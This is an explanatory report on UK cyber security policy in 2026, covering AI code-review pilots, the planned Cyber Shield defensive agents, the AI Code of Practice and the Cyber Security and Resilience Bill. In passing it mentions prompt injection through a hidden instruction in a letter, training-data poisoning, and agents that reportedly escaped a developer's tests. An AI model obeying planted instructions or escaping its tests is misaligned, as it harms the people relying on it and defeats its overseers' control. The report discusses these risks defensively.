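The pilots left many problems for others to find. In November the security firm ControlPlane published the results of a search by its researcher Chris Nesbitt-Smith, who used Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet models. Kobie reports that he found problems in two-thirds of 349 codebases from 33 public bodies. In *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code*, which apparently describes the same work, Lojo (2026) reports more than 100 serious flaws.

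In one of these cases, the Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals, had published code containing a working login credential for its Microsoft systems. The credential stayed online for 18 months, and ControlPlane confirmed that it gave access to all the inspectorate's document sites. Tools like Gitleaks search for forgotten credentials, so finding this one may not have required AI.

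Many of the 33 bodies may not have taken part in the pilots, so this doesn't prove that the pilots failed. But departments' reviews of code before publication evidently miss things, and GC3 had relied on those reviews when it sent the code to AI companies. ControlPlane's search also suggests that government's advantage is mainly that it can repair its own systems. A private researcher could find the flaws with models on general sale, but Nesbitt-Smith couldn't repair the inspectorate's systems.

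### Who did the work

The companies' role in the GC3 pilot was close to ordinary procurement. They supplied the models, and government paid for the tokens. Public staff chose the code, divided the task into steps, wrote the instructions, decided which findings were real and arranged the repairs. AISI's test divided the work in much the same way. Both exercises ran short of experienced people to check results well before they had spent much on AI. A department with £13,000 to spend and nobody who understands its old software should therefore probably hire an engineer first.

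This arrangement also gives departments some choice of supplier. A team that has built a good process can try another company's model in it, which could matter if a supplier raises its prices or the US government restricts access again. Instructions written for Claude might need some rewriting.

Private code will be a harder test. GC3 planned to include it in a second phase, along with more departments and models. Private code may contain worse mistakes because it hasn't gone through the review that precedes publication. Departments will also want to know who at an AI company could read their code and how long the company would keep it. AISI has already used a commercial agent on its own private code, but a research platform is less sensitive than a system that pays benefits or checks passports. For those systems, a department could run an open-weight model on government computers without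 sending any code outside. GC3's results suggest that this would work reasonably well for a first search, though a weaker model might miss something like AISI's five-step attack.

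## What is Cyber Shield, and what would firms do in it?

Cyber Shield is a plan to put AI agents on networks that mostly belong to private companies. The agents would look for weaknesses, watch for intruders and eventually make repairs with little human involvement. The plan is much bigger than GC3's pilots, in which civil servants searched the government's own code and decided what to do about each finding. By early December 2026 Cyber Shield had an outline design, £60 million and an open invitation to partners, but the government doesn't appear to have named any company that has joined.

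### From a speech to a budget

The programme's first public step came on 22 April 2026, when Jarvis gave a speech asking frontier developers to "co-develop AI for national cyber defence". He said the government would set out a formal agenda "in due course". The press release for the speech, *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*, also promised £90 million over three years for cyber resilience. That money goes through existing schemes, partly to help smaller firms, and isn't part of Cyber Shield.

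In a lecture at Bletchley Park on 27 May, GCHQ director Anne Keast-Butler said she wanted the system working within five years and covering energy, water, healthcare, transport and finance, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. The Independent's *GCHQ draws up plans for world-first national AI cyber defence system* (2026) reports that the agents would "detect and flag" threats. Jarvis had described a more ambitious system that would fix vulnerabilities by itself.

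The NCSC published its outline on 7 July. In it, Peter Haigh, the agency's deputy chief technology officer, acknowledged "significant delivery challenges" and wrote that government couldn't build or run the system alone. The programme still had no budget or timeline, as a critic complained in *UK cyber agency plans AI shield for critical networks* (Lagonsin, 2026). HM Treasury announced the £60 million budget on 24 October. In its annual review in November, the agency said the programme would build "agentic detection, analysis and response" (NCSC, *Cyber Shield*, 2026). A response may include a repair, but this wording still commits the NCSC to less than Jarvis described in April.

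### How the agents would work together

The terms "red" and "blue" come from security exercises in which a red team attacks an organisation with its permission and a blue team defends it. Red agents would probe systems for flaws, and blue agents would monitor them and contain any intruder. Running them as a pair should help both. When a red agent finds a way in, the blue agent gets an example of an attack by that route, and if the blue agent misses the attack, its owner learns of a gap in the monitoring. Organisations across the country could adopt approved, standardised versions of these agents, according to teiss' *NCSC unveils AI-powered 'Cyber Shield' initiative for UK cyber defence*.

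According to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*, the agents would identify weaknesses and threats "before progressing towards automated remediation".

Haigh listed six things the system must be able to do, and Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* describes them most fully. Lagonsin reports that the scanning already exists and that the other functions need research, although existing NCSC services and the GC3 pilots do parts of two of these.

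| Function | What it would mean in practice | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable, explainable agents | An operator can trust an agent to change a live system, and can find out why it did | Planned |
| Federated agents | Agents belonging to different organisations can identify each other and cooperate securely | Planned |
| Automated discovery and mitigation | Agents find flaws and reduce the danger faster than people could | Pilots used AI to find flaws in government code, but people handled the results |
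| Shared findings | An attack on one organisation prepares the agents at others | Planned |
| National scanning | The NCSC can see which important systems attackers could reach from the internet | Scanning exists; more AI tools planned |
| National mitigation | One decision protects many organisations, for example by blocking a malicious website | Share and Defend blocks known sites; wider automation planned |

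It isn't entirely clear who would command the agents. Computer Weekly reports that they could run national operations on behalf of the UK or work under the authority of individual organisations. Muncaster describes national operations under the control of those organisations, with no separate role for the state. Computer Weekly also reports that government bodies or regulators might set some of the limits on what the agents do. A company's lawyers would want to settle this first, because the company would have less control over the agents if GCHQ could also give them orders.

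### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Much would still depend on the operator. In a hypothetical example based on the NCSC's outline, a water company's engineers can adjust its pumps from home through a remote-access program. The company joins Cyber Shield and allows the red agent to attack the office network and a test copy of the pump controls, but not the live pumps. Without this permission, the agent's search for weaknesses could be a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

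One night the red agent discovers that a badly formed login request gets past the password check. It confirms the flaw on the test copy and passes the details to the blue agent, which searches several months of login records and finds no sign that anyone has used it. The blue agent then proposes temporarily accepting connections only from the engineers' company laptops. If the company has approved this kind of change in advance, the agent makes it in seconds. Otherwise it alerts the duty manager, who must consider whether an engineer with the wrong laptop might be unable to connect to a failing pump overnight.

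Other organisations use the same program, so they need a warning. The water company has to decide what it will share, perhaps a description of the flaw but not a map of its network. The NCSC could then look for other British systems running the program. Blue agents elsewhere could take the same temporary measure, if their owners allowed it. Someone must also tell the program's maker, because usually only the maker can write a proper fix. The maker may be a foreign firm with no part in Cyber Shield.

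Four days later the maker releases a fix. An agent installs it on the test copy and checks that the pump controls still work. The water company has to update the live system at a time when it can manage without remote access, and will probably want an engineer standing by. The red agent then repeats its attack to check that it fails.

With automatic repair, agents could also install the fix on the live system, but only after the company had decided which machines they could restart and when. In this example, the agents save a lot of time on the first night but very little in the following week, when progress depends mostly on the software maker and the company's engineers.

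### What each group would contribute

The NCSC invited firms and universities to take part and gave them an email address, but it said little about what each should do. The plan does suggest a rough division of work.

Frontier developers would provide models and the engineers who know them best. Jarvis told them that responsibility "goes beyond releasing enterprise software", so he evidently wanted more than their usual products. The developers would probably have to provide versions of their models that don't refuse to look for security flaws, as they already do for AISI's tests.

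ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* reports that the NCSC wants to test the agents with government and critical sectors before moving to products that can spread through the market, so the commercial opportunity for security firms comes later. A small company that took part early would get the realistic testing and important first customer that founders said they lacked, according to the *Growth Action Plan*.

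Infrastructure operators are being asked for the most. They would have to let experimental software onto networks that heat and water supplies depend on, give it access to sensitive records and find staff to supervise it, though they would also gain the most if it worked.

Universities could work on the hard research problems of making agents reliable and explaining their decisions. In October the NCSC added a chapter on AI to its research problem book, a list of questions it wants researchers to tackle. Academics can contribute by working on these questions without joining Cyber Shield.

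### What anyone has agreed

On the day of Jarvis's speech, the government received a parliamentary question about whether it had held discussions with the AI companies at the conference. Narayan (2026) replied a week later, in *Cybersecurity*, that the government was considering "a range of options" and engaged with many stakeholders, but he named no company and didn't say whether the discussions had taken place. He added that "any formal mechanism for cooperation" would have to meet legal, commercial and national security requirements, which suggests that no such mechanism existed yet.

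In July the NCSC was still working out with DSIT how partners could join. DSIT was then broken up within about two weeks of the outline's publication, so the NCSC lost its main partner in government.

The closest thing to a public agreement with a frontier developer is the network defence passage in Google DeepMind's non-binding memorandum, which predates Cyber Shield. Companies may well have held private talks with GCHQ, which rarely discusses its suppliers. But firms can't tell from the public invitation who would own the tools, pay for the models or see the data, and small firms will find that uncertainty harder to bear than Google would.

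### The money and the NERV Centre

Cyber Shield has £60 million, including a £25 million challenge fund for British firms, which leaves £35 million for everything else. HM Treasury did not say what period the money covers, but if it had to last all five years, the £35 million would come to £7 million a year. That could pay for research and a few trials, but not for agents on every important network in Britain. Network operators would presumably have to pay for much of the rest.

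The government will also "scope" a regulatory sandbox for security agents. In a sandbox, companies try out a new product under a regulator's supervision, often with temporary relief from some rules. Scoping means working out whether and how to set one up, so no operator can use it yet.

The £70 million National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre will search infrastructure and the wider economy for weaknesses. HM Treasury described it in one sentence and did not say which body would run it or when it would open. Its purpose closely matches the national scanning on Haigh's list, so it will probably do that part of the work with its own budget.

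"Exposure" normally means what an attacker can reach, such as an old server left connected to the internet. When a flaw in a popular program becomes public, the centre could work out which British organisations are exposed and warn them within hours. Stan notes that the funding announcement came at the end of a week when the PHP2Shell flaws took government websites across Europe offline. A quick and accurate list of affected systems would have been useful that week.

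The centre would find weaknesses, but the owners would still have to fix them. Even before ministers announced it, an executive at the security training company Immersive asked Computer Weekly whether the findings of a large scanner would lead to repairs or "simply disappear into the abyss". GC3's pilots relied on experienced staff to check the results, and a small water company might have only two engineers to do this. The government will train its own cyber and AI specialists at a new NCSC centre in Manchester, but that won't add staff at the water company. Galbraith (2026), in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, argues that both programmes depend on execution as well as technology. The share of NERV's warnings that owners act on before an attacker exploits the flaw would be a much better early test than the number of flaws it finds.

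### Would companies trust it with their data?

Several specialists who commented on the July outline thought the technology would be the easier part. An executive at AttackIQ, which sells security testing, told Computer Weekly that the biggest challenge would be getting government and companies to share intelligence "in a way that is trusted and actionable".

Companies have good reasons to hesitate before reporting a serious flaw. A recipient could use the report to attack the company, and its regulator, its insurer and anyone planning to sue it may also be interested. Recipients face a risk too, because an attacker who gained control of one member's agent could use it to send false warnings that led every other member to block a harmless service.

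The NCSC says the agents will need "underpinning trust infrastructure" and secure ways to cooperate. That requirement is sensible, but it isn't yet a design. The agency could probably make faster progress by promising companies not to pass their reports to regulators, if the law allowed that.

### Who pays when an agent breaks something?

Suppose a blue agent mistakes a busy hospital server for a compromised one and disconnects it, so doctors can't see test results for six hours. Part of the blame might lie with the hospital that authorised the agent, the security firm that built it, the frontier developer that supplied the model, or another hospital whose warning may have set it off.

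According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, the NCSC and its counterparts in four allied countries have warned in guidance that AI agents can act unpredictably and that their failures may be hard to trace. This is one reason the NCSC wants Cyber Shield's agents to be explainable. It also wants a system's owner to authorise any significant change, which helps with safety but probably leaves the owner to bear the first loss and then try to recover it from suppliers. A cautious operator might therefore let the agent only send alerts.

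In August the NCSC gave interim advice that organisations need an emergency way to shut down their AI agents, as CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* reports. This involves a difficult trade-off for a defensive agent, because switching it off during an attack may be what the attacker wants. The operator would still need staff on duty, including overnight, who could take over at once.

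An attacker whose AI agent crashes a server by mistake loses an opportunity, but a defender whose agent does the same causes the disruption it was trying to prevent. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, published in September, Dave Chismon quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and "all defensive problems are political problems". Chismon concludes that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do, but can still do plenty with it. For Cyber Shield, most of the political problems are about permission, and a better model won't solve them.

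### Old systems and basic mistakes

A director at Illumio, which sells tools for dividing up networks, told Computer Weekly that old equipment and slow updates would stop many important organisations from reaching "true machine speed in practice". He also doubted that public bodies and infrastructure operators could keep paying for AI on this scale.

The NCSC advises organisations to rely less on old systems, install fixes quickly and buy technology with security built in. But replacing a water company's control system can take years. Until then, an agent could limit who can connect to the old equipment, as in the example of the pumps. This would reduce the risk without changing the equipment itself, and may be the most useful thing Cyber Shield could do for such operators in its first few years.

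A penetration tester at CybaVerse objected instead that most victims are failing at basics such as strong passwords and correct settings. He thought an AI agent wouldn't flag many of these failures. He may be underestimating the agents, since AISI's models found a serious mistake in the settings of its own research platform. But he is right that a company can ignore an agent's report of a weak password policy. All of these critics work for firms that sell security products or services, so they have some interest in stressing the problems their firms solve. But Haigh, who had the opposite incentive, agreed with them about the difficulty.

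### Five years may be too long

Cyber Shield is due to be fully working by May 2031, five years after the GCHQ lecture. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said of AI's effect on cyber security that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, expects AI-powered attacks on infrastructure by late 2028, about two and a half years before Cyber Shield is due.

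The gap may be smaller in practice, because the NCSC plans to introduce the agents in stages and some early partners should have them well before 2031. But the NCSC hasn't published a date for the first deployment. Stan points out that HM Treasury's October statement also left out when the tools would go into use and how far they could act without human oversight. The National Cyber Action Plan, which Jarvis had promised for the summer, might include some of these details when it appears.

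The models will also change several times before 2031, and AISI's Zero Energy results showed how much better a new one can be. An agent built around one company's 2026 model would soon be out of date, so the NCSC would do better to specify what an agent may do and let operators replace the model inside it.

AI is speeding up repairs as well as attacks. Horne said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month. Operators have to test and install each relevant fix, often on systems they can't easily stop. Cyber Shield would help most with this backlog if agents could test and install fixes safely, but the NCSC has left automatic repair until last in the programme.

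## What are firms asked to do, and what does the law require?

Joining Cyber Shield is voluntary, as is most of what the government asks of companies on AI security. The two main requests, a code of practice for securing AI systems and a general cyber security pledge, have no legal force. The main legal measure, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, was still before Parliament in early December 2026. It would put most of its duties on companies that run essential services, data centres or other people's IT. A company that only builds AI models would have few or no new duties unless ministers or regulators later used the Bill's wider powers to include it.

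Developers have to obey general law. For example, the data protection regulator can fine any company that fails to keep personal data secure. But that law barely covers a model that helps someone break into a water company.

### The Code of Practice

DSIT published the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal. Several would suit any software, such as checking suppliers, testing before release and installing security updates. Others deal with problems specific to AI. For instance, developers should record where a model's training data came from, which would help anyone investigating the kind of poisoning in the 250-document study.

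The Code mainly addresses three groups. Developers create or adapt an AI system, system operators use it in their own organisation, and data custodians control the data it works with. A bank that trains its own fraud detector would be all three. Some provisions use "shall" and others use "should". The Code is voluntary, so "shall" marks only what a firm must do before it can honestly say it follows the Code.

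The government always meant the Code to become an international standard, so it took the text to ETSI, a European standards body that isn't part of the EU and has members worldwide. ETSI published a technical specification based on the Code in spring 2025 and a full European Standard by January 2026. The standard is also voluntary, but buyers can require it in contracts, and American developers have more reason to follow a standard that customers in many countries recognise than a code from one British ministry.

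Suppose an NHS hospital buys an AI assistant that summarises patients' records and drafts letters to their family doctors. The supplier is the developer. The hospital is the system operator, and also a data custodian because it controls the records.

The Code's second principle is to design for security as well as performance. Under it, an AI system should have only the permissions it needs on other systems. This assistant needs to read the current patient's record and save a draft. It doesn't need to search everyone's records, send email or change prescriptions. If the supplier's standard version logs in with an administrator's account, the hospital should ask for a narrower one before signing. A hidden instruction in a referral letter could then spoil one draft, which the doctor might notice, but it couldn't make the assistant send a thousand records to a stranger.

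The twelfth principle is to monitor how the system behaves. The hospital would log which records the assistant opened, for which member of staff, and what it wrote. If it usually opens 30 records in a morning and one day tries to open 3,000, somebody should get an alert. The hospital may not be able to do this alone, because if the model runs on the supplier's computers, some of the logs will be there too. It would have to negotiate access to them in the contract, while it still has some bargaining power.

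DSIT wrote the Code before AI agents were common in workplaces, and the NCSC has since added advice about them. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August the agency recommended sandboxing, human oversight and tight access controls. A hospital that had followed the two principles would already have done much of this.

It isn't clear how many organisations follow the Code, because the government doesn't appear to have published any survey of compliance in the almost two years since the Code was published. It already surveys businesses about cyber security every year, so it could add a few questions at little cost. Asking firms whether they have written down their AI systems' permissions would probably reveal more than asking whether they "follow the Code".

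### The Pledge

The Cyber Resilience Pledge asks for less and isn't specific to AI. Its three promises concern boards, Early Warning and Cyber Essentials. In April the cyber minister, Liz Lloyd, wrote to the heads of more than 180 leading businesses, encouraging them to sign before a formal launch later in the year, according to *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*. The government doesn't appear to have published a count of signatories since then.

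Even 180 signatures would cover only a small share of Britain's large companies. The promise about suppliers could reach many more companies, because a supermarket may buy from thousands of firms. It could also be the hardest to keep, because a small supplier has to pay a few hundred pounds for Cyber Essentials and do the work of meeting the standard. If a supplier refuses and can't easily be replaced, the signatory has to decide what to do.

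Cyber Essentials checks basic controls such as firewalls, updates and user accounts, but it doesn't test whether a hidden instruction can take over a company's AI assistant. A firm could keep all three promises while ignoring the Code.

### How far the Bill has got

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in the Commons on 12 November 2025 (UK Parliament, *Explanatory Notes*, 2025). The bill reached its final stages in the Lords in October 2026, when peers defeated the government twice. One vote called for regular reviews of whether the legislation was fit for purpose, and the other for a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cyber security (Martin, *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, 2026).

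Business Quarter reported that the Commons dealt with the Lords' amendments on 24 November and made its own, which the Lords were due to consider on 7 December. Both Houses must agree on the text before it becomes law. The Cabinet Office was still calling the legislation a Bill on 9 December. Some important duties will depend on secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act, so firms won't have to meet every duty as soon as the Bill passes.

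### Who would have to do what

The Bill extends 2018 regulations that already cover energy, transport, health, drinking water and some digital services, including cloud computing. It adds data centres and companies that run other organisations' computer systems, known as managed IT providers. An attacker who breaks into a managed provider may be able to reach all its customers, because the provider's engineers need powerful accounts on every customer's network.

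According to *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, the Bill covers companies that provide these services in the UK, wherever they are established. As introduced, the Bill exempts data centres with less than one megawatt of IT equipment, or less than ten if a company runs the data centre only for itself. The briefing adds that the Bill covers fewer sectors than the equivalent EU rules and is less prescriptive about security measures.

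A managed IT provider that discovered an intruder would have 24 hours to send its regulator a short notice identifying itself, the service affected and the incident. It would have 72 hours from the discovery to send a fuller report on what had happened and the likely effects. The NCSC would also receive both. The provider would have to report a serious breach of its systems even if every service was still running, which is sensible because an intruder may wait weeks before doing any damage.

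After the full report, it would have to work out which customers the incident had probably harmed, tell them and keep them informed. Data centres and digital service providers would have the same duty. But a genuine warning that asks customers to change their passwords looks a lot like a fraudulent one. In a survey for Exclaimer, an email company, 46% of British adults said they had questioned whether a message they received was genuine. Exclaimer has products to sell, but its advice to agree on a trusted channel before an incident is good.

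Maximum fines are also due to rise. As introduced, the Bill allowed up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for the most serious failures, whichever was greater, and £10 million or 2% for others. The 2018 regulations already capped fines at £17 million, so the maximum would rise only for companies with turnover above £425 million, including large cloud companies, which could no longer treat it as a minor expense.

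The new duties would apply to AI developers mainly because of their other activities. A developer that also sells cloud computing or runs a large British data centre would be covered for that part of its business. If a developer rents space in someone else's data centre, the owner would probably do most of the work of complying. Regulators could also designate a company as a "critical supplier" to essential or digital services, which the UK Government says would subject the most important suppliers to mandatory cyber requirements. A developer would be an obvious candidate if most water companies used its model to control their pumps, but probably wouldn't qualify if two hospitals used it to draft letters.

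Ministers have also considered controlling what operators buy. According to *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026), in August they suggested a possible ban on purchases from risky vendors. A ban would put the legal duty on the operator, but it would also affect developers, who could lose the whole energy sector as customers.

| Measure | Position on 9 December 2026 | AI developers | Operators and other firms |
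|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Voluntary | Build, document and test systems securely | Limit and monitor the AI they use |
| Cyber Resilience Pledge | Voluntary | Same three promises as any other firm | Three promises on boards, warnings and suppliers |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Before Parliament | Covered if they run a regulated service or a regulator designates them | Security duties, incident reports and fines for regulated firms |
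| Rules on AI incidents | Detail left to secondary legislation | Possible, depending on the detail | Likely for regulated firms |
| Ransomware payment ban | Promised in a later bill | Only if classed as critical infrastructure | Public bodies and infrastructure operators |
| Ransomware reporting | Promised in a later bill | Medium and large firms | Medium and large firms |

### Should government follow its own rules?

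The Bill covers an NHS hospital but not the benefits system that was attacked in November. The Prime Minister's Office said ministers plan to write the promised review of government services into the Bill, but the review might not lead to any change.

The Lords' National Resilience Committee called the Bill's scope "limited" on 16 November, before the attack became public. Martin reports that Michael Brunton-Spall, a senior official in the Government Cyber Unit, told the committee that the public sector had "extremely low levels of resilience". Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the government's plans didn't match the severity of the threat.

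Fines would make less sense for a department than for a company, because they would just move public money from one part of the state to another. The other duties don't have this problem. A regulator could inspect the department's systems, and the department could report serious incidents within 24 hours like everyone else. Ministers would also be in a stronger position to ask private firms to meet a standard if their own departments had to meet it.

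### Incidents and near misses involving AI

On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how the Bill could deal better with AI. His examples were reporting near misses, reducing AI risks that spread across organisations, and investigating AI incidents properly so that others could learn from them. The Cabinet Office said the work would include loss of control. The headline of Muncaster (2026), *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, was more definite than the legal part of the announcement, in which the government mostly promised to consider and explore ideas.

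In a near miss, the hospital assistant might try to open 3,000 records and fail because its account doesn't allow it. No patient suffers, so the hospital may see no reason to tell anyone. But if five hospitals reported the same thing in a week, the supplier would know it had a problem with the product. Pilots have long reported near misses, and they are more willing to do so when they don't expect punishment. An AI reporting scheme would probably also need to protect firms from punishment, at least those that report promptly and haven't been reckless.

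The reporting deadlines are poorly suited to questions about AI. A firm may know within 24 hours that an intruder got in, but have little idea whether the intruder used AI. Days after November's attack, Burnham could still only suspect that the attacker had used it. More useful information about the use of AI will probably come weeks later, so the detailed rules should ask for a follow-up report.

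The government tabled its amendment a week after Narayan's statement. Besides the provisions on AI incidents, its new commitments would limit international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance, according to Telecompaper. That may reassure companies worried about where their reports will go.

Smith (2026) gives the new clause a much more dramatic reading in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, arguing that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that didn't comply. On this account, an energy company's use of a model could bring the developer into scope as a critical supplier, even if the model were open-weight. The developer of an open-weight model may not know who has downloaded it.

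Smith's article is an opinion piece against the clause, so it gives the widest interpretation. The official description, that the power is for learning from incidents, is the narrowest. Both could be fair, because a government can take a broad power for a limited purpose and later governments can use it more widely. The coming consultation on secondary legislation will matter more to developers than the clause itself. Smith does have a good point about timing, because the government added the clause at the last main stage for amendments in the Lords, which left peers little time to examine it.

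### The National Cyber Action Plan

The National Cyber Action Plan, published on 9 December, contains more than 40 measures. The most important for private firms are a change to the law on hacking and new rules on ransomware, which is malicious software that encrypts or steals a victim's data to extort payment. Both measures also need legislation.

Public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure would be banned from paying ransoms. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), which announced the ban six days before the Plan, argues that criminals won't bother to attack organisations that can't pay. A hospital attacked anyway would have to restore its systems from backups, so the ban would make good backups much more important.

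The ban on ransom payments may deter criminals less than ministers hope. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government will tell infrastructure operators if the ban covers them but won't publish the full list, for security reasons. Criminals will know that a council can't pay, but they may not know whether a chemicals company can. Many also attack any system they can get into and check who the victim is later.

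Medium and large organisations would have to report a ransomware attack within 72 hours of discovering it and send another report after 28 days. By the usual definition, a medium-sized firm has at least 50 employees, so the vast majority of British businesses would not have to report. The government received just over 300 voluntary reports from businesses in the past year and thinks many more attacks go unreported. It had originally wanted reports from every victim. It had also planned to make victims outside the sectors banned from paying ransoms tell officials before they paid, so that officials could stop payments that broke sanctions. Under the new version, these victims would disclose a payment only after making it.

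The ban and the reporting duty will go into a National Security Bill, so a water company hit by ransomware could eventually have to report the same attack under two laws with different deadlines. Letting the company file one form for both would help, especially in the first three days, when the people who know what happened are also trying to fix it.

The promised change to the Computer Misuse Act 1990 is more closely connected to AI. The Act makes it a crime to access a computer without permission, even if the person only wants to report a flaw. A researcher who finds a password in published code could therefore commit an offence by logging in to check whether it still works. The Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action at a moment of “national reckoning”* (2026) promises a statutory defence so that security companies can test organisations' defences without fear of prosecution.

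Someone testing with the owner's permission is already fairly safe legally, so the defence matters most where permission is missing or unclear. Deciding who can use it will be the difficult part. A rule that covered only established security companies would exclude academics and hobbyists, who also find serious flaws, while a very loose rule would give criminals an excuse. AI agents make the decision harder, because one researcher can now set an agent to test thousands of systems overnight, and a mistake could disrupt some of them. Parliament might reasonably require the researcher to supervise the agent and stop once it has confirmed a flaw. The Cabinet Office's announcement doesn't go into this detail or name the bill that would change the Act.

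### Should AI developers have legal duties of their own?

Ministers haven't ruled out a law for frontier developers. Narayan said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", and he told developers not to release a system if they couldn't control its risks, which for now is only a request. Burnham also asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing. On 9 December, however, Jarvis was expected to say that old vulnerabilities "are not fixed through greater guardrails on AI alone" and that the answer was higher cyber standards across government and industry. Higher standards would help protect an unpatched server, but they wouldn't help much with an agent that escapes from its developer's test.

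These statements may reflect a real disagreement. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, makes the most detailed case for binding rules. Labour, the governing party, has seven of the committee's 11 seats. The report identifies ten gaps in the current approach, including the lack of statutory powers to get access to models, of mandatory incident reporting, of a power to stop dangerous activity, and of protection for whistleblowers. The committee also wants controls on what developers do internally before release, which would cover cases like the agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests.

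Ministers often worry that regulation will slow the spread of AI. The committee argues that Britain won't get the benefits unless people trust AI enough to use it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. This is plausible for hospitals and councils, which have to justify their choices to the public, but less convincing for businesses under competitive pressure, many of which will use AI whether they trust it or not.

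Opponents of binding rules can point to existing delays. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain has no general AI law, so such a law can't explain the 7%. The four-point gap gives a rough idea of what tougher rules might add, but companies may have had other reasons for treating the EU differently. Waiting a month for the best model for finding flaws could also put network defenders at a real disadvantage, while a similar delay to an image generator would only be an inconvenience.

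September's pause in AISI's access is probably the best argument for a statutory duty to provide access, because British law gave Anthropic and OpenAI no reason to refuse the White House's request. A duty would at least have given them one, though they might instead have kept the models out of Britain, and a fine would then have been hard to justify. A duty would work best if it applied when a company offered a model to British customers, because the company would then have something to lose.

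Some peers want to go further and create emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, contrasts this proposal with the argument that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. A shutdown order would be easiest to enforce at a data centre in Britain, whereas nobody can switch off every copy of an open-weight model. If a model runs in the United States, ministers could perhaps block British users, including those using it for defence.

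A duty to report serious incidents would be much easier to introduce than a power to stop a release, because officials wouldn't have to decide which models are too dangerous. Under such a duty, Onwurah would have had a clear answer when she asked what rules covered the attack on Hugging Face. Burnham's proposed international compact already includes prompt incident reporting and independent checks on developers, both of which the committee listed as missing. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Ministers could later put those standards into British law, but they haven't promised to.

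## What are the arguments for and against joint programmes?

Joint programmes make most sense where a company has something the government can't get elsewhere, such as a frontier model with its safeguards off. The case for them is much weaker where a company could protect itself but finds it cheaper not to. Most critics object to the terms of particular deals, and few want the government to stop working with AI companies. In autumn 2026 the main dispute was over whether to give AISI legal powers so that its work would no longer depend on companies' consent.

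Supporters and critics of joint programmes often have different arrangements in mind. *Optimising Cyber Security Public–Private Partnerships*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, says that references to partnerships are often "shrouded in vague generalities". A good argument for letting AISI test a model does not establish whether the government should buy cloud computing from the company that made it.

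### Seeing inside the model

Ministers' basic argument is that the state can't judge a model from the outside. Only the developer can provide a version without safeguards, and no British law requires it to. In reply to a parliamentary question in April about compulsory independent safety assessments, Narayan said that AISI's role was to build evidence for government decisions, and that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Hansard).

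This argument shows that the state needs access, but not that access should be voluntary. Bank supervisors also need companies' internal information, and the law lets them demand documents. Supporters of the voluntary approach can reply that a company ordered to hand over a model may give little help with it. For example, OpenAI let AISI's researchers read its safety monitor's reasoning, which Parliament would have been unlikely to anticipate in an Act. This is a good reason to continue voluntary cooperation, but a weak argument against also setting a legal minimum.

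### Owners who pay only part of the cost

Jarvis's case for working with industry is that if attackers reach the country through privately owned networks, the government can't defend it without the owners' help. Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats* reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 nationally significant incidents in a year, twice as many as the year before, and that hostile states were behind most of them.

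The same article says that companies are most at risk when they fail to update their systems or to use basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company can switch this on without GCHQ's help because it owns the system, but it doesn't always have enough reason to.

Carr (2016), in *Public–private partnerships in national cyber-security strategies*, compared British and American strategy documents and interviewed officials, infrastructure operators and security firms in both countries. The documents described a common challenge, but she found that governments treated cyber security as a public good, while companies treated it as a matter of money and reputation. Operators secured their systems as far as it paid them to, and industry expected the state to deal with organised criminals, terrorists and hostile governments.

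A made-up example shows how large the gap can be. A successful attack would cost a water company £10 million in repairs and lost income, and everyone else £90 million as factories close and hospitals bring in water by tanker. The company has a 10% chance of suffering such an attack each year, and an upgrade costing £1.5 million a year would cut that to 4%.

| Per year | Water company alone | Country as a whole |
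|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the upgrade | £1 million | £10 million |
| Expected loss with the upgrade | £0.4 million | £4 million |
| Benefit of the upgrade | £0.6 million | £6 million |
| Benefit minus the £1.5 million cost | –£0.9 million | +£4.5 million |

A board that looks only at its own accounts will reject the upgrade, although it would make the country £4.5 million a year better off. More meetings with the NCSC won't change the company's costs or benefits, and the directors may already fully understand the threat.

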